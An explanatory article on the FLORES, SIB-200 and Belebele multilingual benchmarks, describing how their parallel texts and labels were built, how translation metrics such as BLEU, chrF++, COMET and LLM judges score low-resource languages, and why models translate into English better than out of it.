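# FLORES, SIB-200 and Belebele: why low-resource language scores are hard to raise and how to read them

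## What are FLORES, SIB-200 and Belebele, and how were they made?

FLORES, SIB-200 and Belebele are public test sets that measure how well computer systems handle many languages. FLORES tests translation in more than 200 languages. SIB-200 tests topic classification, in which the system reads a sentence and names its subject, in 205 languages and dialects. Belebele tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions in 122 language variants. Researchers at Facebook, later renamed Meta, built most of FLORES and all of Belebele. A mostly academic group around David Adelani, then at University College London, built SIB-200. Many of these languages had no comparable test at the time, so much of what people claim about a model's ability in Tigrinya or Khmer is based on one of the three.

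Most systems now run on these tests are language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words and that users can direct with written instructions. Before the model processes a text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. A common English word is usually one token, while a word from a language that was rare in the tokeniser's training text may be split into many, sometimes down to single bytes. GPT-2's list had about 50,000 entries in 2019 and GPT-4o's had about 200,000 in 2024, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

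### Which languages are low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text for a language model to learn from, but it can have many speakers. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) points out that most of the languages in the 101-language version of FLORES have millions of speakers, even where researchers call them low-resource.

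Papers define "low-resource" differently. In *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper behind the 200-language version of FLORES, Meta's translation team (NLLB for short) called a language low-resource if it had fewer than a million public sentence pairs (sentences matched with their translations) with any other language on the team's list. By that rule, 150 of the 204 entries are low-resource and the rest are high-resource. Joshi and colleagues (2020) sorted languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by how much labelled and unlabelled data each has on the web. *SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses those classes, treating 0 to 2 as low-resource (128 of its languages) and 3 as the middle (another 30).

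These labels group together languages with very different amounts of data. In the public collection OPUS, Goyal and colleagues counted 5,000 sentence pairs with English for Odia, 992,000 for Tamil and 289 million for French, and the NLLB rule puts Odia and Tamil in the same group. The labels are also a bit odd near the boundary. The NLLB list classes Serbian as low-resource and Xhosa as high-resource, though a year earlier Goyal and colleagues had counted 7 million sentence pairs with English for Serbian and only 130,000 for Xhosa. Before comparing two averages over "low-resource languages", it is worth checking that both use the same list.

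### The English sentences and their translators

A parallel test set contains the same sentences in the same order in every language, so line 500 in Khmer means the same as line 500 in Zulu. Testers can therefore compare languages on equal content and test translation between any two of them, such as Xhosa to Zulu. With 101 languages, they can test 10,100 translation directions without commissioning a new test for each.

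The name FLORES dates from 2019, when Guzmán and colleagues published separate test sets for Nepali–English and Sinhala–English. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 2,559 validation and 2,835 test examples for the Nepali set. In 2021, Goyal and colleagues rebuilt FLORES around a single body of English text, drawn in equal parts from Wikinews, Wikijunior, which publishes non-fiction for children up to twelve, and the travel guide Wikivoyage. Ten people in the lab selected articles at random, chose a spot near the beginning, middle or end of each, and took usually three to five consecutive sentences, avoiding very short or malformed ones. This gave 3,001 sentences from 842 articles, averaging about 21 words each.

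One of the passages is about insects, presumably from a Wikijunior book. It opens with "Insects were the first animals to take to the air." Four more sentences explain that flight helped insects escape enemies and find food and mates, and that most insects can fold their wings back, which lets them fit into more hiding places. Belebele reuses this passage, and SIB-200 includes its sentences with labels.

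Goyal and colleagues divided the articles into three splits, keeping each article's sentences together. The dev split has 997 sentences and is for use during system development. The devtest split has 1,012, and most published FLORES scores come from it. The NLLB team kept the remaining 992, the test split, behind an evaluation server so that developers could not train on them. The public part of FLORES is therefore 2,009 sentences.

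For each language, one translation agency then translated all the sentences and had other translators on its staff edit them. Software checked whether the text was in the right language, had a plausible length, read fluently, and was not copied from the English. It also checked for machine translation, which was the most significant problem even though the instructions clearly forbade it. If a translator pastes in the output of a commercial engine, that engine will later get a near-perfect score because it is being compared with its own output. Goyal and colleagues flagged a sentence when its overlap with an engine's output passed 50 on a scale of 100. Where two engines supported the language, the overlap with one also had to exceed the overlap with the other by more than 20. If more than a tenth of the sentences were flagged, the agency had to translate again.

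A second, independent agency then graded the remaining translations. Its reviewers recorded errors in grammar, spelling, meaning, naturalness and other categories, rated each one minor, major or critical, and combined them into a score from 0 to 100. A language needed a score of 90 to be included. Because the score is based on the number, type and severity of errors rather than the share of flawless sentences, a set that passed can still contain a fair number of clumsy or wrong sentences. Forty-five of the languages went back for retranslation. The average language took 61 days, and about half of the 101 ended with scores above 95. Goyal and colleagues left out several other candidates that never reached 90.

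### From 101 languages to FLORES+

In 2022, the NLLB team doubled the coverage and kept the same English sentences. The expanded dataset, FLORES-200, has 204 entries. The team looked for languages with a presence on Wikipedia and a reasonably standard written form, and left out those that are mainly oral or have very few speakers. Many of the world's languages therefore have fewer resources than even the least-resourced ones in FLORES.

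Translators had to be native speakers, fluent in English, with at least two years of experience. Reviewers had to meet stricter requirements, but for many languages the team could not find anyone who met them, so it accepted general language degrees or long commercial experience. Before starting, translators and reviewers now also agreed on spelling, script and borrowed words, and tested their approach on 200 sentences. The 73 languages that went through this new procedure took 119 days on average, and the slowest took 287.

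Translators adapted the Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni, Tunisian and Najdi Arabic versions from the Modern Standard Arabic one, with the English text for reference. Acehnese, Banjar and Minangkabau appear in both Latin and Arabic script, and Tamasheq in Latin and Tifinagh. In each case, the agency transliterated the Latin version to produce the other. The 204 entries are therefore written varieties, and a few differ from another entry only in script.

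To test translation from English into Tigrinya, a tester gives the system the English insect sentence and compares its Tigrinya output with the human translation. For Tigrinya into English, the tester gives the system the human translation and compares its output with the original English sentence.

Since 2024, the Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI), a volunteer group of researchers from universities and companies, has maintained the dataset as FLORES+ and invited speakers to add their own languages. OLDI's *Getting Started* guide explains that this is worthwhile because a new translation of the shared text immediately lines up with all the existing ones. Most additions come through a yearly call at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. The WMT (2026) rules ask for human translation by qualified native speakers, preferably checked by a second speaker, and forbid contributors from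 consulting machine output except by prior arrangement.

The 2024 call brought eight new languages and a number of corrections. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) lists two varieties of Ladin (a language of northern Italy), a second form of Norwegian Bokmål, and the dev split in Southern Uzbek. Chuvash, Dargwa and Meadow Mari were added outside the call, as were existing translations into Nko and five languages of India. *CommonLID* (January 2026), an evaluation of language-identification software, reports 222 varieties in the dev split of version 4.1, and *OpenLID-v3* (February 2026) reports 225 for FLORES+ as a whole. The number depends on the release and the split, since not every language has both splits. A change of version can matter more than the count, because contributors also revise old translations, which can change the score for the same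 output.

Each entry also represents only one variety of its language. *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (Ali, Mateus and Mangue, September 2026) presents an extension with three Mozambican varieties (Sena, Nyanja and Xichangana). Xichangana shares the code *tso* with the South African Tsonga that was already in FLORES+, but the two differ in spelling, vocabulary and borrowings. Ali and colleagues scored one set of Google translations of the devtest sentences against both texts, and got 22.4 out of 100 with the South African reference and 7.1 with the Mozambican one. Both references are human translations of the same sentences, so some of the gap may reflect ordinary differences in phrasing, but a Tsonga score is clearly a poor guide to how well a system serves a reader in Maputo.

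### How SIB-200 reused the sentences

Adelani and colleagues built SIB-200 to test understanding in all the FLORES languages. Annotating 200 languages would have cost far too much, so they labelled only the English. Four native speakers, all co-authors, read the 2,009 public sentences and assigned each to one of 15 categories, such as politics, health or travel. Each sentence took up to a minute, and one pass through the set took about 33 hours. A majority vote settled most labels, and a lead annotator decided the 314 cases in conflict.

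The group then removed sentences that fitted no category or gave too little context, such as "In Berlin, police estimated 6,500 protestors". It also dropped small categories such as religion and education, and merged science and technology into one. This left 1,004 sentences under seven labels: science/technology (252), travel (198), politics (146), sports (122), health (110), entertainment (93) and geography (83). Adelani and colleagues used 701 of them for training, 99 for development and 204 for testing.

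The last step was to copy each label to the same line in the other 204 languages, including Nko. Because the texts are parallel, line 500 should have the same topic in every language, so no one had to annotate the translations. The four annotators could have labelled the insect sentence as science or nature. The choice mattered because the group later dropped the nature category, since it conflicted too often with science and geography. If the label was science, the Tigrinya sentence became a test or training item with "science/technology" as its correct answer, though no Tigrinya speaker had judged its topic.

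Goyal and colleagues labelled 1,529 of the 3,001 sentences, just over half, as travel. Adelani's annotators, who read sentence by sentence, found only 198 travel sentences among the 2,009 they read. A sentence about a volcano may come from a travel guide but contain nothing about travelling.

### How Belebele added questions

Belebele, whose name is Bambara for "big", uses whole passages. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The BELEBELE Benchmark*, rejoined neighbouring FLORES sentences into 488 passages averaging 79 words, and had annotators at a language agency write English questions about them. Each question has one correct answer out of four. The passage alone should be enough to find it, and outside knowledge should not help. After five rounds of feedback and statistical checks for questions that a model could answer by shortcuts, 900 questions remained, one or two per passage.

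One of the two insect questions asks what an insect gains by folding its wings back. The options are food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. Food, mates and flying all occur in the passage, so matching words helps little. Only hiding spaces follow from the folded wings, and a reader needs three of the passage's five sentences to rule out the other options. The other question asks which of four things the passage does not connect with flight, and the answer is life span.

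Human translators then put the questions and answers into the other languages, and a second person proofread them. The translators matched each question to the wording of the existing FLORES passage, even where they noticed faults in it, because Bandarkar and colleagues had decided that repairing FLORES was outside their project. The finished set covers 122 language variants in 29 scripts. These include Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Nepali and Sinhala in Latin letters, which FLORES lacks. Annotators produced these versions with the help of conversion software. For the 83 FLORES languages without translated questions, a tester can present the passage in that language and ask the question in English.

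| | FLORES+ | SIB-200 | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translate a sentence | Choose one of seven topics | Choose one of four answers |
| Public items per language | 997 dev, 1,012 devtest | 701 training, 99 development, 204 test | 900 questions on 488 passages |
| Coverage | 225 varieties (February 2026) | 205 languages and dialects | 122 variants |
| New human work in each language | The translation | None | Questions and answers |

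### One English text under three tests

FLORES, SIB-200 and Belebele share much of their text. The public part of FLORES has about 42,000 English words, at 21 words per sentence. SIB-200 labels half of those sentences. Belebele's 488 passages total about 38,600 words, so they cover roughly nine-tenths of the same text.

A model that does well in Tigrinya on all three has therefore passed three different tasks on one small body of writing. This is useful evidence because producing a Tigrinya sentence takes more than recognising its topic, but it is weaker than good results on three unrelated texts would be. A bad Tigrinya translation of the insect passage can lower scores on all three tests, and a model trained on the passage may score higher on all three. The splits do not prevent this. Adelani and colleagues pooled dev and devtest before making their own split, so fine-tuning a model on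 the SIB-200 training sentences almost certainly exposes it to part of the FLORES devtest.

Adding more benchmarks does not always add new material. FLEURS, a common test of speech recognition, is a spoken version of FLORES in 102 languages, and OLDI's *Related projects* page also lists a version in American Sign Language.

All of this text started out in English. Goyal and colleagues chose English because many smaller Wikipedias have few well-formed articles and very few translators can work directly between, say, Aymara and Thai. They knew that every non-English sentence would be a translation, with the stiff wording called translationese, but guessed that this would hardly matter while systems for low-resource languages still made severe mistakes. That was a reasonable guess in 2021, but it becomes less safe as the systems improve. Speakers of languages such as Tigrinya did not choose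 Belebele's topics or think up its questions, and Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not capture what is particular to a language or its culture.

Translating from English also limits who can contribute, because in many places the people able to translate into a local language learned French, Portuguese or Russian at school instead. OLDI therefore accepts translations from other languages too. The Ladin translators used German, Italian and Friulian versions alongside the English, and Ali and colleagues had their three varieties translated from Portuguese. But the Portuguese sentences in FLORES were themselves translated from English, so the Sena sentence about the first animals to fly, translated from "Insetos foram os primeiros animais a irem para o ar", is two translations away from the original.

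## How is a translation score calculated, and what does it mean?

A FLORES score usually measures how closely a system's output matches a human translation of the same sentence, called the reference translation. Older formulas count shared words or letters. Newer methods use a neural model trained to predict human ratings, or have a large language model grade the translation. Projects use these methods in place of bilingual readers because few can pay readers in 200 languages. How well the methods substitute for a reader varies a lot from language to language.

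### BLEU and chrF++

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, compares n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, it divides the number of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference by the total number in the output. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. An n-gram counts no more often than it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" ten times gains nothing. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty, BP:

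BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the output has at least as many words as the reference. If the output has c words and the reference has r, with c less than r, BP is e^(1 − r/c), so an output 10% shorter than the reference loses about 10% of its score. Without the penalty, a system could score well by translating only the words it was most likely to get right.

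Because the formula multiplies the precisions, a single zero makes the whole score zero. Smoothing prevents this by replacing the zero with a small number. By default, sacreBLEU, the usual program, counts half a match for the first n-gram length with no matches, a quarter for the next, and so on.

chrF++ mostly counts letters. It takes runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, and adds single words and word pairs, which makes eight kinds of n-gram. (Plain chrF leaves out the words.) For each kind it computes the precision and also the recall, which is the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. It then averages the eight precisions into P and the eight recalls into R, and combines them:

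chrF++ = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The standard β is 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. Leaving something out therefore costs more than adding something.

Suppose the reference is "The children walked from our house to school yesterday" and a system writes "your" instead of "our". Eight of the nine words match, as do six of the eight word pairs, four of the seven triples and two of the six four-word sequences. The two sentences are the same length, so BP is 1 and BLEU is 100 × (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6)^(1/4), or 59.7. chrF++ is higher, at 90.7, because most of the letter sequences still match (P is 0.895 and R is 0.911).

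The same sentence in Turkish, "Çocuklar dün evimizden okula yürüdü", has five words. The third contains *ev* (house), *-imiz* (our) and *-den* (from). If the system writes *-iniz* instead of *-imiz*, the word means "from your house", which is the same mistake as before and changes one letter. Four of the five words and two of the four pairs match, but every run of three or four words includes the wrong word, so unsmoothed BLEU is zero. With smoothing, p₃ is 1/6, p₄ is 1/8, and the score is 30.2.

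| Output language | Difference from the reference | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | "your" for "our" | 59.7 | 90.7 |
| Turkish | *evinizden* for *evimizden* (the same mistake) | 30.2 | 81.7 |
| English | "kids" for "children" | 75.1 | 79.8 |

The Turkish suffix lowers BLEU by 70 points and chrF++ by 18. This is the main reason to prefer chrF++ for languages that pack a lot of grammar into each word. Neither formula accounts for meaning, however. In the last row, "kids" is a good translation, yet chrF++ drops further for it than for the wrong pronoun because more letters change. BLEU ranks the two correctly, but only because "children" comes near the start of the sentence, where fewer word runs include it.

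### How the metric cuts up words

BLEU depends on what counts as a word. If a program split *evimizden* into *ev*, *imiz* and *den*, the faulty Turkish sentence would score 41.1 instead of 30.2. If it split the whole sentence into letters, the score would be 91.3. Goyal and colleagues warn that finer splitting can raise BLEU with no change in the translation. The metric does this splitting after the system has finished translating, and it is separate from the model's own tokeniser.

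The usual tools split text into words at spaces and punctuation. Khmer and Burmese do not put spaces between words, so these tools can treat a whole phrase as one word, and one wrong character then makes the whole phrase count as wrong. Hindi and Japanese have special tools, but most languages have none. Goyal and colleagues wanted one method for every language in FLORES-101, so they trained SentencePiece on text from all of them. SentencePiece learns frequent pieces of words from raw text and does not need spaces. It learned 256,000 pieces, and BLEU computed over these pieces is called spBLEU.

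The FLORES-101 paper compared spBLEU with BLEU computed using each language's usual word-splitting tool. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put things in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.99 for several languages, including French, Hindi and Chinese, but 0.41 for Tamil. Scoring by single characters gave an even lower correlation for Tamil, at 0.31. The paper also compared spBLEU with human rankings of systems for three languages. spBLEU matched the human order exactly for Pashto, the only low-resource language of the three, but that test covered just five systems. This is rather limited evidence for a metric that people now use on 200 languages.

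SentencePiece was also trained on much more text in some languages than in others. Goyal and colleagues sampled text from small languages more often than their share of the data, but repetition adds no new words, and they list no monolingual text at all for Shona and Nyanja. When a language's words are rare in the training text, SentencePiece tends to break them into short pieces, unless a related language has supplied longer ones. Shorter pieces move the score closer to what it would be if calculated letter by letter. Two languages can therefore have the same spBLEU even though their translations differ in quality. There are also two versions of spBLEU, because FLORES-200 came with a new SentencePiece model, and their scores are not interchangeable.

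chrF++ mostly avoids the problem, but its word counts still need spaces. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) uses plain chrF for Khmer, Burmese and Chinese for this reason, while *LaoBench* (2025) keeps the default chrF++ for Lao, which also runs its words together. The choice matters. If precision and recall average 60 over the six character lengths and the two word counts contribute nothing, chrF is 60 and chrF++ is 45.

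### One score for a thousand sentences

A devtest score combines results from 1,012 sentences into a single number, which can be done in two ways. Corpus BLEU adds up the matching n-grams and the total n-grams over the whole test, then applies the formula once. The alternative is to score each sentence and take the average. The faulty Turkish sentence scores 30.2 and a perfect ten-word translation scores 100, so their average is 65.1. Corpus BLEU for the pair is 81.8, because the longer sentence supplies more n-grams and the short one's missing triples are pooled with the longer one's matches.

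Corpus scores and averaged sentence scores can also rank systems differently. In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024), corpus BLEU and corpus chrF correlated with their sentence-based versions at only 0.50 to 0.55, less than they correlated with each other (0.77). The paper favours sentence averages. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, used such averages for a statistical test but called them technically incorrect for BLEU and chrF. Papers report both kinds of score. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025), for example, reports averaged sentence chrF, which readers should not compare with another paper's corpus chrF.

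### Which scores can be compared across languages

For translation into English, the metric compares the output from every FLORES language with the same 1,012 original English sentences, and it splits the text in the same way each time. If a model scores 35 from Zulu and 25 from Khmer, its English from Zulu overlaps more with those sentences. The comparison still needs some care because the source texts differ. A Zulu text is easier to translate back into English if its translator followed the original closely, and harder if the translator made mistakes. Some of the overlap may also come from names that the model copied.

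Translation out of English has no such common yardstick, because the references are in different languages, with different numbers of words per sentence and different amounts of grammar inside each word. In the example above, one mistake left BLEU at 59.7 in English and 30.2 in Turkish, and no formula converts one scale into the other. In a language with several accepted spellings, a correct translation can also fail to match the reference because it spells a word differently. The same problem applies to the two directions of a single language pair, so scores of 30 from Tigrinya into English and 20 from English into Tigrinya do not by themselves show how much harder the second direction is.

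Unrelated sentences score above zero on chrF++, and how far above varies by language. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (2026) measured this by pairing each reference with the wrong sentence, using a literary text instead of FLORES. The mismatched pairs scored 11.5 chrF++ in English and between 9.3 and 10.8 in the Uralic languages, because any two texts in one language share many letter sequences. Model translations into four of the languages scored 2.0 to 5.4, lower than the mismatched pairs. BLEU and chrF++ scores also fall in very different ranges. Translations from Komi-Zyrian, a language of northern Russia, scored 25.3 chrF++ and 5.7 BLEU.

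Fixed quality thresholds are doubtful for the same reason. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* treats a translation as usable at 30 BLEU and 45 chrF++, but a system may have to translate considerably better to reach 30 BLEU in one language than in another.

Comparing two systems in one language, with the same references and settings, is much safer. Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a gap has to be before human raters are likely to see a difference too. For 80% confidence, the gap was about 3.0 points of BLEU, 2.8 of chrF or 4.0 of spBLEU. They pooled 14 language pairs, most of them well-resourced, so these figures are rough guides for Khmer or Luo.

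### Learned metrics

A learned metric such as COMET can give credit for "kids" because it compares more than spelling. COMET starts from a multilingual encoder, a neural network already trained on raw text in many languages. The encoder turns the source sentence, the output and the reference into three lists of numbers. A smaller network combines the lists and predicts the rating a person would give. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between these predictions and ratings that people gave on a scale from 0 to 100. A related metric, COMETKiwi, works without the reference.

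MetricX also predicts ratings but uses a larger network. Its 2025 version starts from the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma 3. It is trained first on overall ratings and then on a mixture that includes detailed error counts, in which a minor error generally counts as one point and a major error as five. Scores run from 0 to 25, and lower is better, the reverse of COMET.

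A language can be missing from such a metric in two ways. The encoder may not have been trained on it, or nobody may have rated translations into it. The 2022 version of COMET, still a common baseline, uses the encoder XLM-R, which covers about 100 languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Somali and Xhosa but not Igbo, Yoruba or Luo. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) warned that metrics built on XLM-R would be unreliable for languages it doesn't cover. The ratings cover far fewer languages and come mainly from WMT's yearly translation contests. By Goyal and colleagues' count, the low-resource languages in those contests up to 2020 were Latvian, Kazakh, Gujarati, Lithuanian, Inuktitut, Khmer, Pashto and Tamil. A second collection adds ratings of translations from Nepali and Sinhala into English, but none of these languages is African.

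Newer metrics have the same gap. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) criticises xCOMET and MetricX-24 for being trained on only a handful of translation directions, and proposes BLASER 3, whose encoder is meant to extend to thousands of languages. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) advises caution with its own COMET and MetricX scores because neither metric was trained on ratings of Esperanto. Its main metric is chrF++, which recent shared tasks found to agree with human judgments better than BLEU does. All four metrics, however, followed similar trends.

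How closely a metric matches human judgment varies by language and translation direction. In *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023) had native speakers rate machine translations of FLORES-200 sentences, mostly between English and African languages. For English to Swahili, COMET's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.74, against 0.57 for chrF++. For Luo, COMET was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.06, against 0.28 for chrF++. COMET's correlation was 0.50 for Yoruba into English but only 0.15 for English into Yoruba.

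Wang and colleagues then built AfriCOMET by replacing the encoder with one that had received further training on 17 African languages, while keeping the existing non-African ratings. The average correlation rose from 0.33 for COMET to 0.44, and for Igbo from 0.37 to 0.62. Adding a small set of African ratings did not improve the ranking, perhaps because the set contained only 99 source sentences with one rater per translation. The correlation for Twi stayed at 0.10. For Xhosa it rose only from 0.07 to 0.15, but the Xhosa translations were so good that their median human rating was 100, which left few differences for a metric to rank.

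Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, supplied the missing ratings, more than 63,000 in all, for news translated into 13 African languages. These are averages over the ten language pairs in their test.

| Method | Average rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| COMET (2022) | 0.34 |
| BLEU | 0.37 |
| chrF++ | 0.49 |
| AfriCOMET (later version) | 0.54 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.63 |
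| SSA-COMET | 0.63 |

Standard COMET came last, behind BLEU. The figure for chrF++ is probably slightly too high, because Li and colleagues removed ratings that clashed badly with chrF, assuming they were annotation mistakes. Disagreement between human raters also limits how well any metric can match their ratings. In Hausa, the two raters' scores correlated at only 0.48, and SSA-COMET reached 0.50, so there was little room for improvement. SSA-COMET failed more clearly on Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique that was absent from its encoder's training data. The raters agreed fairly well (0.58), but SSA-COMET scored 0.33, below chrF++ at 0.41.

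The WMT25 evaluation task, which Lavie and colleagues organised, had similar results for African languages. On a separate set of African-language translations, most metrics had a correlation below 0.4 with human judgments, and for Emakhuwa it was around 0.1. chrF did about as well as MetricX-25. In the main task, chrF was also better than COMET and MetricX-25 at ranking systems across 14 language pairs with references, which surprised Lavie and colleagues. chrF came out ahead partly because some translation systems had been trained to score well on COMET or similar metrics, which raises the score faster than the quality. Without those systems, COMET's agreement with people on which system is better rose from 0.71 to 0.77, close to chrF's 0.79.

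Learned metrics also missed cases where some systems wrote in the wrong language, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each method identified disastrous translations, using a score that falls with both misses and false alarms. For Bhojpuri, a second human rater scored 78% and COMET scored 30%. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) therefore reports chrF alongside SSA-COMET. A high learned score with a low chrF can mean that the translation is fluent but has little to do with the source or is in the wrong language.

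### Language models as judges

The newest approach is to give a general language model the source and the translation, sometimes with the reference, and ask for a score. This needs no rating data, and large models have been trained on more languages than the encoders in older metrics. In Li and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched SSA-COMET on average and did much better on Emakhuwa, at 0.49. Its prompt included five rated examples, and the models did considerably worse without examples. Removing the reference lowered Gemini's average only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. Asking the models to list the errors before giving a score made them less accurate.

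At WMT25, GPT-4.1, given no examples or reference translation, was the best of the general models at identifying the better of two systems overall (0.85, against 0.79 for chrF). It was worse than chrF at comparing translations of the same passage, at 0.49 to 0.55. A judge like this may be suitable for ranking systems on the whole of FLORES but unreliable for identifying which Khmer sentences need correcting.

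Later studies disagree about low-resource languages. Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, cite earlier work in which language models without reference translations often did worse than COMETKiwi on these languages. They collected 5,000 English–Malayalam translations with ratings and short remarks on what was wrong. Small models trained on the ratings and remarks did better than COMETKiwi-type metrics and larger language models. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, includes a case in which GPT-4o and people showed almost no agreement on quality.

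In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash's scores correlated with native speakers' scores at 0.73 or higher in all five languages tested, including Khmer and Javanese. The correlations for COMET and chrF++ were between 0.27 and 0.62. The newer model probably explains part of the difference from WMT25. The way agreement was measured also explains part of it, because a correlation over many different sentences rises when a scorer can tell easy sentences from hard ones, while the WMT25 passage test compares only translations of the same text.

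Metrics don't always agree less with native speakers when a language has less data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that four learned or embedding-based metrics agreed with native speakers slightly better in Bengali (0.29 on average) than in Thai (0.24), and much better than in Chinese (0.09). But all three figures are low, and Bengali has far more text than Luo or Emakhuwa. For languages like those, the only way to find out whether a metric works is still to have native speakers rate a few hundred translations.

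## Why do models translate out of a low-resource language better than into it?

A language model that can translate Tigrinya into readable English often produces poor Tigrinya when translating from English. The same gap appears for most low-resource languages in FLORES. Part of the gap comes from the metrics, but a good part reflects a real difference in translation quality.

### The gap on FLORES

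*LingBench++* (Lian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a benchmark of linguistics puzzles, but it includes a side experiment that tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model, on FLORES-200. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model translated the first ten sentences in each language to and from English. These sentences probably come from only two to four articles. The average chrF was 64.3 into English and 43.9 out of English.

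| Language | chrF out of English | chrF into English | Empty replies out of English (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.5 | 72.1 | 0 |
| Mandarin Chinese (simplified) | 40.8 | 66.4 | 0 |
| Kinyarwanda | 59.1 | 65.8 | 0 |
| Zulu | 58.6 | 74.6 | 0 |
| Khmer | 43.5 | 73.4 | 0 |
| Tigrinya | 26.4 | 61.4 | 0 |
| Umbundu (Angola) | 20.0 | 44.9 | 3 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 18.5 | 65.0 | 4 |
| Nuer (South Sudan) | 6.7 | 21.8 | 6 |
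| Kabiyé (Togo) | 0.4 | 39.0 | 7 |

Each row is based on only ten sentences, and Lian and colleagues call their single run preliminary, so any one row could easily move by several points. The overall pattern is more reliable because it is based on nearly 2,000 translations in each direction. A shortage of data also hurt translation out of English more than translation into it. The rank correlation between a language's chrF and its resource class (Joshi's 0 to 5) was 0.60 out of English and 0.47 into English.

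The same gap appears on other test sets. For Kokborok, a language of northeast India, the best system in *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) scored 38.6 BLEU into English and 15.3 from English into Kokborok. Meta's *Omnilingual MT* system produces non-trivial translations from about 1,600 languages, but into only about 1,200. The gap can reverse when a system is bad in both directions. The best Kokborok scores at WMT in 2025, from systems whose only training text was the Bible, were 7.0 into Kokborok and 3.0 into English.

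### How much of the gap comes from the metric?

Chinese has a gap of 26 points in the table, although few languages have more text. This is probably because chrF scores a translation by matching runs of characters against a reference. A Chinese character usually stands for a syllable or a whole word, so one word that differs from the reference removes a large share of the matches in a sentence. In Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters, Gemini scored slightly higher out of English (68.5) than into it (67.3). Tigrinya's script also has one character per syllable, so chrF probably inflates its gap of 35 points too.

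Comparing similar languages avoids much of this problem. Kinyarwanda, Nyanja, Kimbundu and Umbundu are all Bantu languages with long, heavily inflected words in Latin letters, so chrF should be about equally strict for each. Yet the gap is 7 points for Kinyarwanda and Nyanja, 20 for Kimbundu and 25 for Umbundu. Kimbundu and Umbundu are in the lowest resource class, one below Kinyarwanda and Nyanja. Resource class doesn't fully predict the gap (Kongo, also one class up, has a gap of 25), but the metric is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

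Learned metrics can make the opposite mistake and hide the gap. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *NiuTrans.LMT*, present a family of translation models for 60 languages, which they built on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. These are the averages for the largest version on the FLORES-200 devtest:

| Languages | BLEU out of English | BLEU into English | COMET out of English | COMET into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
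| High-resource | 35.0 | 38.2 | 89.6 | 88.5 |
| Medium-resource | 32.1 | 40.2 | 90.4 | 89.1 |
| Low-resource | 19.8 | 35.8 | 87.7 | 87.2 |

For low-resource languages, the gap is 16 points on BLEU, but there is no gap on COMET. BLEU probably exaggerates the difference, because the group includes languages without spaces and languages with very long words. But COMET is unreliable here too, because Luo and colleagues used it as the reward in the last stage of training, so the model learned to produce translations that score well on it. English into Tibetan scores 93.1 on COMET and 2.8 on BLEU. BLEU is unreliable for Tibetan, which is written without spaces, but a COMET score above the one for German (88.9) is not believable either. COMET's encoder was never trained on Tibetan. From Tibetan into English, where the output being scored is in English, the COMET score falls to 74.0.

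The starting model provides cleaner evidence because it had not yet trained on COMET. Luo and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with three worked examples in the prompt. Its COMET score was lower when translating out of English than into it, by about 1 point for high-resource languages, 6 points for medium-resource ones and 19 points for low-resource ones (56.8 against 75.4). COMET tends to score output too high in languages it does not cover, so the true gap may be wider.

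### Why reading takes less data than writing

Related languages can help a model more in reading a low-resource language than in writing it. Gemini scored 83.1 from Yiddish into English, higher than from German, and 77.0 from Ligurian, a language of northwest Italy. Much of the vocabulary of Yiddish is close to German, and much of Ligurian's is close to Italian, so a model trained on German and Italian can work out most of a sentence. To write Ligurian, it has to get the exact differences from Italian right. From English, Gemini scored 42.7 into Yiddish and 48.1 into Ligurian. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026), a study of six varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, calls this transfer asymmetry.

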